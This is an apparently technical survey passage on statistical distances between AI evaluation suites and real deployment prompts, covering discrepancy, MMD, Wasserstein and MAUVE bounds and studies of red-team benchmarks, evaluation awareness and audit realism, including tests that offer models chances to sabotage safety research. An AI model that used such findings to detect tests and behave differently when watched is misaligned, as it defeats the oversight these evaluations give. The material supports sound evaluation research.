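A distribution has low effective support if a small set of inputs, which may be unknown, has nearly all the probability. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if the set has s members, on the order of s samples are enough to learn the distribution approximately, even if nobody knows s in advance. An evaluator can check from data whether this assumption holds. If 97 per cent of fresh prompts already occur in an earlier part of the log, the prompts seen so far cover about 97 per cent of the traffic. The check is likely to succeed for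 topics, menu commands or short search queries, but it will fail for free text.

Known structure reduces the number of samples needed even further. If prompts consist of 100 independent yes-or-no features, identity or closeness testing at ε = 0.1 takes about 1,000 samples, by the formulas collected in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' paper on testing product distributions. Without independence, identity testing would take about 10^15 samples even at constant error. Less is known about richer structures. The first closeness test for Bayesian networks to improve on the obvious methods appeared only in *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026).

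*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives tests for distributions in which a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the input) determines each probability. When two such distributions are far apart, simple events are enough to reveal the difference, so the tester doesn't have to consider other events.

Samples can refute a structural assumption but not confirm it. A few thousand prompts would show that code and brackets occur together too often to be independent. But even if 100 features passed every such check, the true distribution might still be uniform over a secret random half of the 2^100 combinations, which is far from every product distribution. Bun and colleagues note that it is likewise impossible to test whether an arbitrary distribution is Gaussian in TV distance.

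The natural assumption for numerical vectors is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar probabilities. The evaluator can divide the space into cells and compare how often each cell occurs in the two samples. With three coordinates and ten intervals for each, there are 1,000 cells, which is about as manageable as 500 topics. With 768 coordinates there are 10^768 cells, so smoothness helps only if the vectors have a low effective dimension, meaning that they vary mainly along a few directions. Samples can show that this is roughly true at the scale of the gaps between them, but they can't rule out finer structure. For example, points from a secret list of 10^14 vectors would look just as smooth. Even if the assumption holds, the resulting bound applies only to the vectors. Two prompts that differ by the word "not" may have nearly the same vector, although a chatbot should answer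 them in opposite ways.

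## Distances limited to a chosen class of tests

Samples of free text can't show that TV is small, because TV covers every event, including membership of a secret list of prompts. The standard way round this is to choose a class C of events in advance and take the largest difference within it:

d_C(P, Q) = the maximum over events S in C of |P(S) − Q(S)|

d_C is a maximum over fewer events than TV, so it never exceeds TV, and a large d_C proves that TV is large. A small d_C gives a narrower guarantee than a small TV. If the set of inputs on which a system fails belongs to C, the system's failure rates in testing and deployment differ by at most d_C.

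If C contains only the four single types in the four-type example, d_C is 0.35, the gap for exam questions. A chatbot that fails on all writing requests and all requests for advice has a failure rate of 0.25 in testing and 0.65 in use. This gap of 0.40 is larger than d_C because C contains no event that combines two types.

A restricted class needs far fewer samples. Suppose the evaluator writes down K events before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of every event in a sample of m prompts is within

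√(ln(4K/δ)/(2m))

of its true probability, for both samples at once. With a million events, 4,000 test prompts and a million logged ones, these errors are 0.048 and 0.003. All million gaps are then correct to within about 0.051, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of possible prompts, N, doesn't appear in the formula. If testers and users secretly drew from two random halves of the same prompts, the gaps would still come out small. That would be correct for the listed events, although TV would be 1.

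Infinite classes can also work if they have finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the events in the class can split in every possible way. The error is then roughly √(VC dimension/m). For example, the class of all halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of n features with a threshold, has VC dimension n + 1. With m = 4,000 prompts, the error is about 0.07 for 20 features but 0.44 for the 768 coordinates of a typical embedding (the numerical vector that a model computes from a text). With so many coordinates, some weighted sum will appear to separate even two samples from the same distribution.

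### Disagreements between classifiers

Ben-David and colleagues chose the class of events to suit classifiers. Take a filter that decides whether a chatbot should refuse a prompt. It makes a mistake wherever its rule h disagrees with the correct rule f. Nobody has f written down, so the distance considers every pair of rules in some class H:

disc_H(P, Q) = the maximum over h and h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|

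Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, described a more general version, which they called the discrepancy distance. It replaces the probability of disagreement with the average of any loss L(h(x), h′(x)), so it also works for rules that output numbers. For yes-or-no rules, the two distances are the same.

If h and f both belong to H, the filter's error rates differ by at most disc_H. Usually no rule in H is perfect. Let h* be the rule whose error rates in testing and deployment have the smallest sum, and call that sum λ. Wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or h disagrees with h*. So

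deployment error of h ≤ Q(h ≠ h*) + deployment error of h*

Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + disc_H(P, Q)

P(h ≠ h*) ≤ test error of h + test error of h*

Adding the three lines gives Ben-David and colleagues' bound:

deployment error of h ≤ test error of h + disc_H(P, Q) + λ

An evaluator can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled prompts, but λ depends on the correct answers for deployment prompts, which unlabelled logs don't contain. A small discrepancy is therefore reassuring only if some rule in H would work well in both settings.

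Mansour and colleagues also bound the sampling error. One part of the bound depends on how well the rules in H can fit random labels. The rest is the same for every class, and is about 0.075 at 95 per cent confidence for 4,000 test prompts and a million logged ones.

Very different distributions can have a discrepancy of zero. If the rules are linear functions w·x with weight vectors of length at most 1, and the loss is the squared difference, the average loss between two rules depends only on the average products of pairs of coordinates. The discrepancy is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two matrices of these averages, which is easy to compute. But a single feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same average square as a standard normal variable, so the discrepancy between these two distributions is 0 even though their TV is 1.

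### Why the search is hard

The computation is much harder for yes-or-no rules. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proved that computing the discrepancy is NP-hard for halfspaces, even when both distributions are finite lists of points that the algorithm can read in full. Even deciding whether the discrepancy is close to 0 or close to 1 is NP-hard.

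The proof starts from a learning problem with noisy labels that researchers already knew to be NP-hard. Given points labelled plus or minus, in nearly equal numbers, an algorithm must decide whether some halfspace gets almost all the labels right or whether no quadratic rule does noticeably better than guessing. The reduction puts the plus points in one list and the minus points in another, and the new problem is to compute the discrepancy between the lists.

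If a good halfspace exists, it disagrees with the rule that always answers minus on almost every plus point and almost no minus point, so the discrepancy is close to 1. Conversely, if two halfspaces disagree noticeably more often on one list than on the other, then whether they disagree at a point predicts its label better than guessing. This predictor is a quadratic rule, because the sign of the product of the two halfspaces' weighted sums shows whether they disagree. So if no quadratic rule predicts better than guessing, the discrepancy is close to 0.

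The TV between two finite lists takes seconds to compute, but for free text it gives almost no information about the distributions they were drawn from. The discrepancy between the lists is informative about those distributions, but it is harder to compute because it requires searching for the best pair of rules. Training a classifier to tell the lists apart is a heuristic version of this search. It can stop at a poor rule, so it gives only a lower bound on the discrepancy.

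The search is manageable with very few features. With one feature, a halfspace is a threshold and two thresholds disagree on an interval, so sorting the points is enough to find the worst interval. But Klivans and colleagues note that every known algorithm takes exponential time in general, even for halfspaces and decision trees.

### Kernel averages

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the search by using a class of functions over which the maximum has a formula. It starts from a kernel K(x, y), which measures the similarity between two inputs and equals the inner product of two vectors ψ(x) and ψ(y). The algorithm uses only K, so the vectors may have infinitely many coordinates. The class contains every function f(x) = v·ψ(x) where the weight vector v has length at most 1. MMD is the largest difference, over this class, between a function's average under P and its average under Q.

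That difference is the inner product of v with the gap between the average vectors of P and Q. It is largest when v points along the gap, so MMD is the length of the gap. Expanding the square gives

MMD² = average K(X, X′) + average K(Y, Y′) − 2 × average K(X, Y)

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. In the four-type example, let K be 1 for two prompts of the same type and 0 otherwise. Then MMD² is the sum of the squared differences, 0.205, and MMD is 0.45. This exceeds the TV of 0.40 only because functions in the class can run from −1 to 1. With K(x, x) at most 1, MMD is never more than twice TV.

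If K(x, x) is bounded, the sample size needed doesn't depend on the dimension, which Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) list in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* among the main advantages of kernel methods. If the kernel maps each prompt to a vector of length at most 1, the average of m of these vectors typically lies within 1/√m of the true average, or about 0.016 for 4,000 prompts. Computing the distance takes one kernel evaluation per pair of prompts. That is 16 million evaluations between two samples of 4,000, but about 500 billion within a log of a million, so an evaluator would normally use only part of the log.

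MMD is weak at detecting differences that are spread over many inputs. If someone randomly splits N prompts into two equal halves, the MMD between the halves is typically at most about 2/√N for any bounded kernel the evaluator fixed beforehand. For the set of all 20-token prompts, this is less than one ten-millionth, while TV is 1.

MMD is also hard to turn into a useful bound on the difference between the failure rates in evaluation and deployment. If the failure probability r(x) equals v·ψ(x) for a vector v of length B, the two rates differ by at most B × MMD. With 500 topics and the same-type kernel, a chatbot that fails on half the topics has B = √250, or about 16, so an MMD of 0.02 only guarantees that the rates differ by at most 0.32. Nobody knows B for a real chatbot, and it is very large if failures depend on small changes of wording.

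### Moving one collection onto the other

The Wasserstein distance uses couplings, as TV does, but it takes account of how different the mismatched inputs are. For a chosen distance ρ(x, y) between inputs,

W(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings of P and Q, of the average of ρ(X, Y)

If the distance ρ between every two different inputs is 1, the Wasserstein distance W equals the total variation distance TV. A finer ρ can assign similar prompts a smaller distance. For example, if changing a date stamp counts as a distance of 0.001, and the tests and real use differ only in their stamps, W is at most 0.001, although TV is 1 when they have no stamps in common.

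The guarantee applies when the failure probability r changes slowly between nearby inputs. If r(x) and r(y) never differ by more than L × ρ(x, y), the difference within each coupled pair is at most L × ρ(X, Y), so the failure rates differ by at most L × W. For a chatbot that fails on a tax question only after a certain date, L is 1,000 and the bound is 1, which holds for any two failure rates. Whoever chooses ρ is therefore assuming which input changes affect the system.

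*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points to optimal transport algorithms for computing W. These algorithms find the matching between two samples with the smallest total distance. Matching m points with m others exactly takes about m³ steps, which is feasible for 4,000 prompts but not for a million. The number of samples needed is a bigger problem. When points fill a cube with n coordinates, a typical point is about m^(−1/n) of a side length from the nearest of m sampled points. For 4,000 samples, this is 0.06 with three coordinates and 0.66 with twenty. Halving the error with twenty coordinates takes about a million times as many samples, unless the data vary mainly along a few directions.

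Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, tried transport distances on embeddings of text generated by GPT-2 models of several sizes. Without clustering, the distance from human writing was larger for a medium-sized model than for a small one. It also shrank as the machine text got longer, the opposite of what they expected. Clustering the embeddings first fixed both problems, but the resulting distance still disagreed with human judges about some of the models.

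### Sorting embeddings into bins

Their own measure, MAUVE, also sorts embeddings into clusters. A language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors from both collections into k bins. This gives two histograms, again called P and Q here. For each λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE forms the mixture R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

(exp(−w·KL(P‖R_λ)), exp(−w·KL(Q‖R_λ)))

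where w is a positive scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points, extended to (0, 1) and (1, 0). It equals 1 when the histograms are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. The mixtures keep KL finite even if one collection has nothing in some bin.

MAUVE values depend on w, so a single value has no meaning on its own. If each prompt type is a bin, the four-type example gives a MAUVE of about 0.97 with w = 1 and about 0.62 with w = 5, while TV is 0.40 in both cases. It makes more sense to compare several suites with the same settings.

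The number of bins is a compromise, because binning can hide differences while small samples create spurious ones, as *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021) discusses. Pillutla and colleagues prove a bound for a close relative of MAUVE that averages the divergences over λ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error with k bins and a sample of size m is about √(k/m) + k/m from sampling and 1/k from binning. The main terms balance when k is near the cube root of m. For 4,000 prompts, that means 16 bins and an error of about 0.06 from each source.

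The 1/k term assumes a suitable division of the inputs into bins. One always exists, but finding it may require already knowing P and Q. With two secret halves, for example, two bins would be enough if they matched the halves, but clustering by meaning would put equal shares of both halves into every bin.

In their experiments, embeddings from GPT-2 and from RoBERTa, another language model, ranked text generators almost identically. Averaged word vectors did about as well, but they ignore word order, so with them MAUVE can't distinguish a collection of texts from the same collection with the words of every text shuffled. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) applies MAUVE to real user prompts, using 1,000 from each of the two distributions compared.

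The table compares the five measures, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measure | What it compares | Samples for error ε | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based distance | Probabilities of events in a class | VC dimension/ε² | Easy for a short list of events, often hard otherwise | Events outside the class |
| Discrepancy distance | Average losses between pairs of rules | Complexity of the class/ε² | NP-hard for halfspaces, easy for linear rules with squared loss | Failures that no pair of rules expresses |
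| MMD | Averages of functions with bounded weight vectors | 1/ε² | m² kernel evaluations | Differences spread over many inputs |
| Wasserstein | Averages of slowly changing functions | (1/ε)^n for three or more coordinates | About m³ steps for an exact matching | Sharp changes between similar inputs |
| MAUVE | Histograms of embeddings | k/ε² for fixed bins | One embedding per prompt, then clustering | Any difference within a bin |

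If an evaluator can name the features that matter, a long list of explicit events is probably the best of these choices. The resulting distance is easy to compute, its error bound holds for every P and Q, and anyone can read the event with the largest gap. The other measures are more useful for finding differences that nobody thought to list.

### Learners that may refuse

Klivans and colleagues take another route and don't estimate a distance at all. In their model, testable learning with distribution shift, a learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. The labelled examples could be test prompts that experts have marked as dangerous or harmless, and the unlabelled ones could be logged prompts. The learner either rejects or outputs a classifier, and it must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

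- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on Q.
- Completeness: if Q equals P, it accepts.

Soundness holds for every Q, so even an unusual deployment distribution can't cause the learner to give a false guarantee. But the learner may reject whenever Q differs from P, even if the difference is harmless. The basic definition also assumes that some rule in the class labels both sets of inputs correctly. Klivans and colleagues prove that without this assumption, every learner's error bound must grow with λ.

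One of their methods is moment matching. The learner averages every product of a few features over the unlabelled inputs and rejects if any average differs noticeably from its value under P. With 100 yes-or-no features and products of up to four of them, there are about four million averages. If they all match, the learner fits a low-degree polynomial to the labelled examples and uses its sign as the classifier.

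This works when every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average under P. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a low-degree polynomial, so its average depends only on averages that the learner has checked. A good fit under P is therefore a good fit under Q, even if the distributions differ in other ways.

Another method works for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The learner uses the labelled data to narrow the boundary's location to a thin region, then checks that few unlabelled inputs fall there. The distribution of inputs outside that region can change without affecting the guarantee.

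These algorithms require P to be a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution over lists of yes-or-no answers. They are much slower when labels are imperfect. For general halfspaces under a Gaussian, the running time is n^O(log(1/ε)) with perfect labels and about n^O(1/ε²) with imperfect ones. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, setting the hidden constants to 1 gives about 40,000 steps with perfect labels and 10^200 with imperfect ones. For some classes, such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that every learner of this kind needs time exponential in n, although faster algorithms exist when P and Q are the same.

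### Testing around one classifier

In their 2024 paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues connect this approach to discrepancy. Once the learner has chosen a classifier g, comparing every pair of rules is unnecessary. It is enough to compare g with the rules that could still be correct, which form a neighbourhood N(g):

localized discrepancy = the maximum over f in N(g) of Q(g ≠ f) − P(g ≠ f)

If the correct rule lies in N(g), a small value means that g makes at most slightly more mistakes on Q than on P. A smaller neighbourhood makes the test easier, but g must be trained more accurately to ensure that the neighbourhood contains the correct rule.

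Their fastest test is for classifiers that answer yes only if several linear conditions all hold. It checks that few unlabelled inputs lie near the boundary of any condition and that few lie far from the origin. If neither answer is rare under a Gaussian P, and g rarely disagrees with the correct rule under P, then every input on which they disagree is near g's boundary or far from the origin. This is true of each individual input, so it holds for any Q. The test runs in time polynomial in the number of features, the number of conditions and 1/ε, although training can take exponential time.

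The test also accepts a wide range of deployment distributions, including some with several peaks or heavy tails. This is useful because an evaluator knows that P and Q differ and would learn nothing from a test that rejects every difference.

These results are still far from covering language models. The 2025 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues extends testable learning to neural networks, and its algorithm runs in polynomial time for one hidden layer of sigmoid units under suitable conditions on P. With more layers and any sufficiently smooth activation functions, the bound on running time is exponential. For a toy network with three layers, ten units in the first hidden layer and ε = 0.1, the bound is around 10^380 steps, even with its unspecified factors set to 1. The theory covers classifiers and functions that the learner itself fits, on numerical inputs from a well-behaved P, so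 it gives no way to certify an existing chatbot on free text. Checking whether logged prompts cluster near the boundary of a trained failure predictor still seems a sensible diagnostic, but no theorem supports it for such a predictor.

### From pairwise judgments to a distance

A human or a language model can also serve as the test. In studies of how realistic evaluations look, a judge often sees one test item and one real item and has to pick the real one. Suppose that the items are independent draws from P and Q in random order, and that the judge is right with probability A. Then

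TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A))

The proof uses the part that P and Q have in common. As in the best coupling, we can draw a test item by taking it from a shared distribution M with probability 1 − TV and from P's excess otherwise. We can draw a real item in the same way, from M or from Q's excess. Here the two draws are independent, so both items come from M with probability (1 − TV)². In that case swapping them changes nothing, and the judge is right exactly half the time. In all other cases the judge is right at most every time. So

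A ≤ 1 − ½(1 − TV)²

and solving for TV gives the result. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the same inequality in the form A ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2. There A is the AUROC of a detector, which is the probability that it scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one.

| Pairwise accuracy A | Lower bound on TV | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
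| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The last column shows the mistake of treating a pair as a single item. For single items, an accuracy of A proves that TV is at least 2A − 1. This follows from the formula for the best discriminator, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies to detecting machine-written text. Pairs are easier to judge because recognising one item also identifies the other. In the four-type example, the best judge is right 70 per cent of the time on single prompts and about 76 per cent on pairs. Putting 0.76 into the single-item formula would give 0.52, well above the true distance of 0.40. The formula for pairs gives a valid bound of 0.31.

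No better bound is possible from A alone. Suppose that a fifth of the prompts in each collection are the word "hello" and that the judge can tell which collection every other prompt came from. TV is then 0.80. Both prompts are "hello" in 4 per cent of pairs, and the judge guesses right in half of those, so A is 0.98.

An observed accuracy also has sampling error. If a judge is right on 900 of 1,000 independent pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives A ≥ 0.861 with 95 per cent confidence, which reduces the lower bound on TV from 0.55 to 0.47. If the evaluator matches the two items in each pair by topic, they are no longer independent draws from P and Q, and the formula instead bounds the average distance within topics.

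If each side of the pair is a batch of k prompts, the formula gives a lower bound on the TV between batches. The batch TV is at most k times the single-prompt TV, so an accuracy of 0.98 on batches of ten proves only that the single-prompt TV is at least 0.08.

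## Measured gaps between evaluation suites and deployment inputs

Researchers have measured gaps between collections of prompts in several settings, always through embeddings, lists of features or model judges. Such measurements can rank gaps by size or prove that TV is large, but they can't prove that it is small.

### How much real prompts differ from one another

An evaluator who builds a test suite from old logs needs to know how much real prompts change. Seegmiller and Preum studied this with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. The researchers kept the first message of each English conversation, removed duplicates, and formed 192 pairs of collections. The second collection came from a later period in 64 pairs, a different group of users in 56,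 and a different place in 72. The user groups were based on both how early people joined and how often they wrote. The nine places included California, Paris and Tokyo.

| Difference between collections | MAUVE | Typicality score | Lower bound on average TV | Loss rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.00 | not measured | not measured |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 44% | 37% |
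| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE equals 1 for identical histograms. A score of 0.54 is clearly below the 0.96 for random samples of the same size, though the score is not itself a distance.

The typicality score does give a lower bound on TV. It is the fraction of random pairs, with one prompt from each collection, in which the second collection's prompt is more typical of the first collection. The score is 50 per cent for identical collections and was 37 per cent for collections from different places. A judge who assigns the more typical prompt to the first collection is therefore right in 63 per cent of pairs, and the formula for pairs from the previous section gives a TV of at least 0.14. The bound is low because the score reduces each prompt to a single number. Perplexity, another of the scores, put different user groups slightly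 closer together than random samples, so it did not detect that shift.

Some of the gap between places may be an artifact of the data. One example prompt from Paris is in French, so the English filter evidently missed some conversations. Both example prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports, which suggests that a few heavy users may dominate a place's prompts.

### What a loss rate of 73 per cent means

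Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether the shift affects the quality of a model's answers. For each pair of collections, they fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of a base model on prompts and replies from the first collection, and another copy, the oracle, on data that included the period, group or place of the second. Both copies answered the same 100 prompts from the second collection, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won. Across three base models, the test used 81 fine-tuned models, not counting the oracles, and 57,600 comparisons.

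The average loss rate against the oracle was 73 per cent. A model can lose every comparison and still give acceptable answers if the oracle's are slightly better, so the loss rate doesn't measure how far performance fell or how often the models failed. Two equally good models would each lose 42 per cent of comparisons if they tied in 16 per cent, as the models did over time. The result over time, 44 per cent losses and 37 per cent wins, is therefore a modest disadvantage.

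For user groups and places, the oracle won almost nine comparisons in ten and lost one or two in a hundred. That is a surprisingly large gap between two lightly fine-tuned copies of the same base model. Seegmiller and Preum report no comparison between models trained on separate samples from the same group, so it is unclear how much of the 88 per cent win rate comes from the shift in prompts.

The shift scores only partly predicted losses. Over time, both the shift and the loss rate grew as the gap between training and use widened. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo did better than most on prompts from California, with a MAUVE of 0.54 and a loss rate of 77 per cent. But across time periods, the same average MAUVE came with a loss rate of only 44 per cent. A change of user group caused twice as many losses as a change of period, despite a smaller shift.

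The choice of oracle probably explains some of this. Seegmiller and Preum split the data into twelve equal "months", numbered from 0. For prompts from month 7, the oracle trained on a sample from months 0 to 7, while the model it was compared with might have trained on months 0 to 3. In that case, about half of the oracle's training data came from the same months as the other model's, and only an eighth came from month 7. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's training data came from the relevant group or place, so its advantage was much larger.

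TV can't bound a loss rate, because a loss rate compares two systems on one distribution and the TV guarantee concerns a single system on two distributions. Checking the guarantee would require running the same model on both collections and comparing its failure rates. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a suite sampled from last year's logs, or from one region's, will differ measurably from what other users send now.

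### Attack suites and ordinary chat

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the research lab at the security company APIsec, compared two safety benchmarks with real prompts. The benchmarks, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), contain prompts meant to elicit harmful help from a model. The real prompts were 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

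The average similarity between the embeddings of two benchmark prompts was 0.19, but between a benchmark prompt and a real one it was 0.055. A method based on word counts gave nearly the same figures. If these are average cosine similarities, they imply a lower bound on TV. Projecting each normalized embedding onto the benchmarks' average direction gives a value between −1 and 1, which averages √0.19 = 0.44 on benchmark prompts and 0.055/0.44 = 0.13 on real ones. These averages can differ by at most 2 × TV, so TV is at least about 0.15. The true distance must be much larger, since a reader could tell the two kinds of prompt apart far better by checking whether a prompt requests something harmful.

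Kaur also computed MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the transport distance between the embeddings' projections onto many random lines. Distances between benchmarks and real prompts were 0.014 to 0.020, and distances between benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022. By these measures, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from ordinary chat. This may be due more to the measures than to the benchmarks. A random line through 384 dimensions rarely points along the main difference between two collections, so the sliced distance understates even an obvious difference. An MMD of 0.02 implies only that TV is at least 0.01.

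A reasonable objection is that adversarial suites are supposed to differ from ordinary traffic, because their designers want to know how a system responds to attackers, who send only a small share of prompts. Kaur makes this point and claims only that the two benchmarks don't represent ordinary use.

The objection has a precise form. Let α be the share of deployment prompts that are attacks. Then

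deployment failure rate ≤ α × (test failure rate + TV between the suite and real attacks) + (1 − α) × failure rate on ordinary prompts

Suppose attacks make up one prompt in 1,000. A suite that matched the attacks perfectly could be at a TV distance of 0.999 from all traffic, yet it would give the right failure rate for attacks. If the suite were at a distance of 0.10 from real attacks, and the system failed on 2 per cent of test prompts, attacks would add at most 12 failures per 100,000 deployment prompts. The useful distance is therefore between the suite and real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to measure it with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

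The test failure rate in that formula is also uncertain. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful reply to 520 independent prompts, its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Benchmark prompts often come in families written from the same template, which makes them less informative. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

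### Concepts that benchmarks leave out

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for subjects that benchmarks miss. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of "concepts", each with an automatically written label. They ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly each benchmark activated each concept.

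The ten benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, about one per cent of the total. The missed concepts included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Individually, every benchmark except Vectara, a test of factual accuracy, missed at least 30 per cent of the concepts. English football was among the best-covered subjects. In a separate analysis of SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark built from twelve software projects, compilers and computer security were among the least-covered subjects.

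The study compares benchmarks with the concepts that one model represents, many of which real users may rarely mention. It has no Q, so it doesn't estimate a distance between P and Q. To turn missing concepts into a distance, someone would have to count them in real prompts. If no prompt in the suite contained a missing concept but 2 per cent of real prompts did, TV would be at least 0.02. This bound would be approximate, because Bohacek and colleagues also call a concept missing when its average activation is very low but not zero.

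A benchmark can also omit a concept on purpose. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which of Llama's concepts were relevant to each benchmark, and it picked between 5 and 35 per cent of them. Still, some gaps look like oversights. For example, AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, lacked the concept of assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively.

### Language models as discriminators

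A language model can also read a transcript and guess whether it comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five either-or questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, or accuracy on random pairs, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The formula for pairs gives corresponding lower bounds on TV of 0.31 and 0.53.

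Both bounds depend on how the researchers assembled the two pools. Agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer task, make up 24 per cent of the evaluation pool and 44 per cent of the deployment pool. This difference reflects the curators' choices and is enough by itself to make TV at least 0.20. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their deployment pool comes from public sources and is unlikely to match any provider's traffic. Only providers have that data, and OpenAI has published a comparison with its own traffic.

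Transcripts also contain the assistant's replies, so a judge may be telling two models apart rather than tests and real use. Li and colleagues had six models judge deployment transcripts from all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. On average, these scored 0.155 lower than the other models' transcripts, where a lower score means more like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own model didn't remove the effect, so they recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family.

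This limits what the AUROC figures prove. If the same model answers all the prompts, the distance between single-turn transcripts equals the distance between prompts. But transcripts from different models can be far apart even when the prompts are identical. The two engines that Price and colleagues compared were far apart, and two different models would probably differ more. Strictly speaking, 0.31 and 0.53 are therefore lower bounds only on the distance between transcripts.

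In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a weighted sum of a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reply, so their result concerns prompts alone. In all six open-weight models tested, this sum separated WildChat prompts from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Because the sum is a function of the prompt, the data processing inequality applies, and an AUROC of 0.7 implies a TV of at least 0.23 between the two prompt distributions. Choosing the best of many layers may have inflated both figures a little.

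### The same tasks in a simulated setting

A simulated test can differ from real use in the task it sets or in the environment it simulates, such as the user's messages and tool results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, separated the two in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Their real transcripts came from colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each session. The researchers then ran these tasks in their own simulated environment, where another model played the user and produced the tool results.

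Given one real and one simulated transcript, most of the tested models did slightly worse than chance at picking out the simulation. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.13. The same models did better when the simulation used the institute's actual test scenarios, which gave the model opportunities to sabotage safety research.

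Let R be the distribution of transcripts from real tasks in the simulated environment. By the triangle inequality,

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P, R) + TV(R, Q)

The first term on the right measures the difference in tasks, and the second measures the difference in environment. The results suggest that tasks account for most of the difference the models detected. But accuracy near one half does not set an upper bound on TV(R, Q).

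Souly and colleagues argue that differences in tasks may be partly unavoidable, because the risks they study arise in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. If models later do such work in deployment, Q will move closer to the tests. The measured distance is therefore between the tests and current deployment, even though the tests may be meant to cover future deployment.

### Realism win rates

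In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic automated audits look to the models they test. In an audit, one model plays the user and simulates the tools, and the target model responds. Another instance of the target model acts as a judge, comparing the audit's transcript with a real one and picking the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so its accuracy at picking the real transcript is one minus the win rate.

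The researchers then tried to make the audits more realistic. Before each step of an audit, an instance of the target model criticised the auditor's draft, the auditor revised it, and the target model chose the most realistic version. The table gives the win rates for 149 scenarios before and after this refinement, and the lower bounds on TV implied by those rates.

| Target and judge | Win rate before | TV at least | Win rate after | TV at least |
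|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0.80 | 7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0.86 | 6% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 0.55 | 26% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.32 |

These bounds are high, but they don't account for sampling error. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared every audit with the same 40 real transcripts, 20 from WildChat and 20 from safety researchers' sessions with Claude Code, so the thousands of pairs contain only 40 independent draws from real use. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for such comparisons gives a margin of error of 0.19 for the judge's accuracy at 95 per cent confidence. Accounting for this error lowers the bound for Opus 4.8 from 0.80 to 0.35 before refinement and from 0.63 to 0.27 after it. For Sonnet 4.6 after refinement, the bound is 0.05.

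The lower bounds fell after refinement, but the distance itself may not have. The same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the result, so refinement may have removed only the differences that this model can detect. A different judge might still tell the two kinds of transcript apart as easily as before.

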